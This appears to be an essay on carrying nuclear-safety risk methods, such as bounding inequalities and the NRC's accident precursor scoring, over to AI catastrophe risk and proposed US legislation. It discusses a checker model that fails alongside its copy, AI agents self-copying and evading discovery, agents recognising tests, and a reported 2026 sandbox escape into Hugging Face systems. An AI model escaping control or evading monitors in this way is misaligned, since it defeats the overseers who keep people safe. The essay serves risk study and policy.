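Deliberate misuse is a weaker objection to transferring these methods, because the older industries never solved it with probabilities either. Reactor risk assessments usually leave out sabotage, and nuclear plants rely on guards and fences instead. Leaving out misuse matters much more for AI, because it is one of the main dangers and someone can misuse a model from anywhere.

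The most distinctive problem is that a company may run very many copies of one model. Suppose an AI agent does something harmful once in 1,000 tasks, and a second AI system that checks its work misses one harmful act in 100. If their failures are independent, a harmful act gets past the checker once in 100,000 tasks. But if the checker is a copy of the agent, it may fail to recognize the same acts as harmful. If it misses half of them, one gets past it every 2,000 tasks, which is 50 times as often. This is a common-cause failure, as when two flight computers fail because they run the same faulty program.

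Running many copies of an AI system also builds up operating hours much faster than reactor engineers can. By the rule of three, it takes 3 billion failure-free hours to show that something fails less than once in a billion hours. A million copies running day and night would reach that total in 125 days. But the result would apply only to the conditions the copies had met. If none of them had had a chance to seize control of a power grid, their clean record would be no evidence about what they would do with that chance. The company might also release a new model before the 125 days were over, and the record would then cover only the old one.

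### What a bounding theory provides

In 1942 American physicists asked whether an atomic explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would burn through the whole atmosphere. Nobody had exploded an atomic bomb, so they had no record to consult. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others dealt with the question.

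An explosion heats the air around it, and in hot enough air atomic nuclei can react and release more energy. The hot air also loses energy to its surroundings. The reaction can keep itself going only if it gains energy faster than it loses it. To rule this out, the physicists had to show that at every temperature the air might reach,

greatest possible energy gain < smallest possible energy loss

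Their calculations showed that the losses always won, and the first bomb test went ahead in 1945.

The physicists used the inequality in place of a probability estimate. They didn't have to list every way a bomb might go wrong, because the inequality applied to all of them. When they were unsure of a reaction rate, they could assume the worst and check whether the inequality still held. Even so, Konopinski and two colleagues called for further work in their 1946 write-up of the argument. Their caution was wise, because eight years later other weapons scientists badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test by leaving out some of the reactions.

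Nobody has such an inequality for advanced AI. The article's example of an extraordinary claim is a warning by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Physical limits help a little, because a model that needs a rack of specialised chips can't run on a hacked home router, so the number of suitable chips limits how many copies could run at once. But a few copies could control millions of hacked routers remotely, and no known law limits what a given number of copies can achieve.

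The article concludes that people who warn of catastrophe owe the public extraordinary evidence, but its own example fits the opposite conclusion at least as well. In 1942, nobody had to prove that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere before the physicists building it took the possibility seriously and worked to rule it out. AI developers can't yet rule out catastrophe, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the danger is large.

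### How the NRC scores near misses

Regulators can learn from accidents that almost happened, even without a theory. The Lewis review of 1978 recommended studying such events at reactors, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event that would have led to core damage if certain other things had also gone wrong.

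The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. The law requires plant owners to report certain faults and shutdowns. Reviewers at a national laboratory discard about 85% of the reports as unimportant. For each of the rest, an analyst takes the plant's own risk model, marks which equipment failed, leaves everything else at its usual failure rate, and recalculates the chance of core damage.

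The imaginary plant with two backup pumps loses its normal cooling once in ten years. Each pump fails independently once in 100 demands.

| What happened | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling lost, both pumps worked | 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cooling lost, pump A failed, pump B worked | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| Pump A broken for three months, cooling never lost | 0.1 × 0.25 × (0.01 − 0.0001) | about 1 in 4,000 |

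In the last row, the analyst calculates how much the broken pump added to the risk over the quarter of a year when nobody could have relied on it. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. It reports significant precursors to Congress. The most recent one on its list is from 2002, when cracks and other damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio led to a result of about one in 170.

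According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and only 262 scored above the threshold of one in a million. Three of those, including the Browns Ferry fire, scored above one in ten.

The scores matter more than the count, because a count does not show which incidents account for most of the risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors in ten years, the lowest total for any decade of the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside electrical power, accounted for about 65% of the risk from all 74.

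Precursor scores omit hazards that the underlying risk models omit. The NRC began including earthquakes in every score for faulty equipment only in 2018, and most of its plant models still omit internal fires and floods. The programme also excludes security incidents, so its scores have never required an estimate of what an intelligent adversary would do next.

### Scoring the break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during tests. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which an OpenAI agent running on two of the company's models escaped from its sandbox and broke into several outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that it was responsible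 and had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a configuration mistake connected the company's models to the internet during tests that were supposed to be simulations.

These incidents can still count as precursors even though the companies had told the models to hack and had removed some of the protections. A precursor analyst would mark a missing safeguard as failed, then calculate what might have happened next. Accidents can also happen when people have deliberately turned safeguards off. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test for which operators had disabled safety systems.

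The comparison fails at the calculation step. To score the Hugging Face incident, an analyst would need to estimate the probability that such an agent, once inside, would copy itself elsewhere, avoid discovery and go on to do enormous damage. If one analyst estimates one in 100 and another one in a million, only the first would consider the incident a significant precursor. The NRC can reduce such disagreements using records of how pumps have performed, but nobody has records of how often similar agents try to seize power.

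Researchers could measure some of the other steps by replaying the incident thousands of times in a closed copy of the network, switching on one safeguard at a time, and recording how far the agents get. Nobody can do this with a reactor accident. The results might be too reassuring if the agents recognised the replay as a test, but they would still be better than a guess. *Simplified Expert Elicitation Guideline For Risk Assessment Of Operating Events* (Boring, Gertman and colleagues, 2005) likewise advises precursor analysts not to ask experts for what experiments or operating records could provide.

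A useful AI programme would also need to know how often nothing went wrong. Suppose one company reports four break-ins and another reports one. If the first ran 4 million tests and the second 100,000, the second company's rate is ten times as high. Each report should therefore include:

- how many runs or hours of similar work the company's models had done
- which model it was and which tools it could use
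- which safeguards were on, which failed and which worked
- how long the fault had existed before anyone noticed

The NRC's programme shows how to use the last of these. If a backup generator fails its monthly test, and investigators find that it could not have done its job at any time since its last successful test, analysts count it as unavailable for the whole month. A company that found an unexpected internet connection in a test environment could work out when the connection opened and count every test since then.

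Reporting would have to be compulsory, because otherwise the most careful company would look the worst. It would also have to cover the whole industry, because no single AI company is likely to have enough serious incidents to reveal a trend. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the nuclear programme has likewise always aimed mainly to measure the risk from all operating plants together.

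For now, the incidents of 2026 can serve as precursors in a limited sense. They show which barriers failed, which is enough to justify fixing those barriers, but they don't yet support a numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### What developers have promised

The most detailed commitments are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to model how their systems could cause large-scale harm and to estimate its probability and severity in numbers or words. They must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They define this limit mainly by tiers of model capability, with a safety margin. A company can therefore meet the code without calculating a probability comparable to a nuclear safety goal.

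Developers' own safety policies also rely mostly on capability thresholds. For example, a company might promise to strengthen security once a model can give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. Testers can check such a threshold more easily than a probability. But as Touzet and colleagues point out, a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate, since the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

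Anthropic and Google DeepMind add safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has objected that people who write them tend to look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them try to show that the system is unsafe, which seems more useful.

In November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on a forecast like this makes sense when waiting for proof could mean acting too late, but outsiders can't check it the way they could repeat a test. Anthropic could partly fix this by publishing how much progress it expects by a given date, so that others could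 later score the prediction.

Outside assessors have also started work inside the laboratories. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the evaluator METR access like that of employees, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. Both companies can remove some confidential material from the assessors' reports. These arrangements govern access but don't set a level of risk at which anyone must stop. Independent experts can't estimate much from press releases, so the access should still improve every other method.

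The US government has encouraged external audits of AI developers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September that included internal and external auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation can extend independent monitoring to every company.

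AI companies may have their own reasons to police one another, since one company's disaster would hurt all of them. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls them hostages of each other and recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because American electric utilities mostly served separate regions when they began to inspect each other's reactors, while AI companies compete for the same customers.

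### What Congress might require

None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026. They differ in what would trigger government action.

| Proposal | Stage | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, under revision | Rules on risk plans, incident reports and outside audits |
| MONITOR Act | Announced | Government tests and approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests, with evaluators inside companies |
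| American AI Security Act | Introduced | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | A rule that companies must be able to shut systems down |
| National AI Charter Act | Outline only | A licence to operate, plus safety tests |

None of them appears to set a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. That is probably sensible, because a company and its regulator might never agree on whether a model's risk was one in 1,000 or one in a million. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Even without a numerical limit, someone would have to decide how likely a catastrophe must be to qualify.

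Capability tests raise the same question less explicitly. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Whoever chooses the passing score has to judge how much a given ability adds to the danger.

The AI Kill Switch Act depends least on probability estimates, since an inspector can ask a company to demonstrate a shutdown. It would also require companies to report incidents within 15 days. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the incident its sponsors were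 responding to. A precursor programme built on those reports would miss some of the best evidence.

Any release test also needs staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, warned that the requirement in one proposed scheme would have force only if the government's testing agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It thought government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading developers. Staffing would matter under the American AI Security Act because a company could release its model if the NSA didn't finish reviewing it within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. The NRC, by contrast, doesn't have to license a reactor if its staff run out of time.
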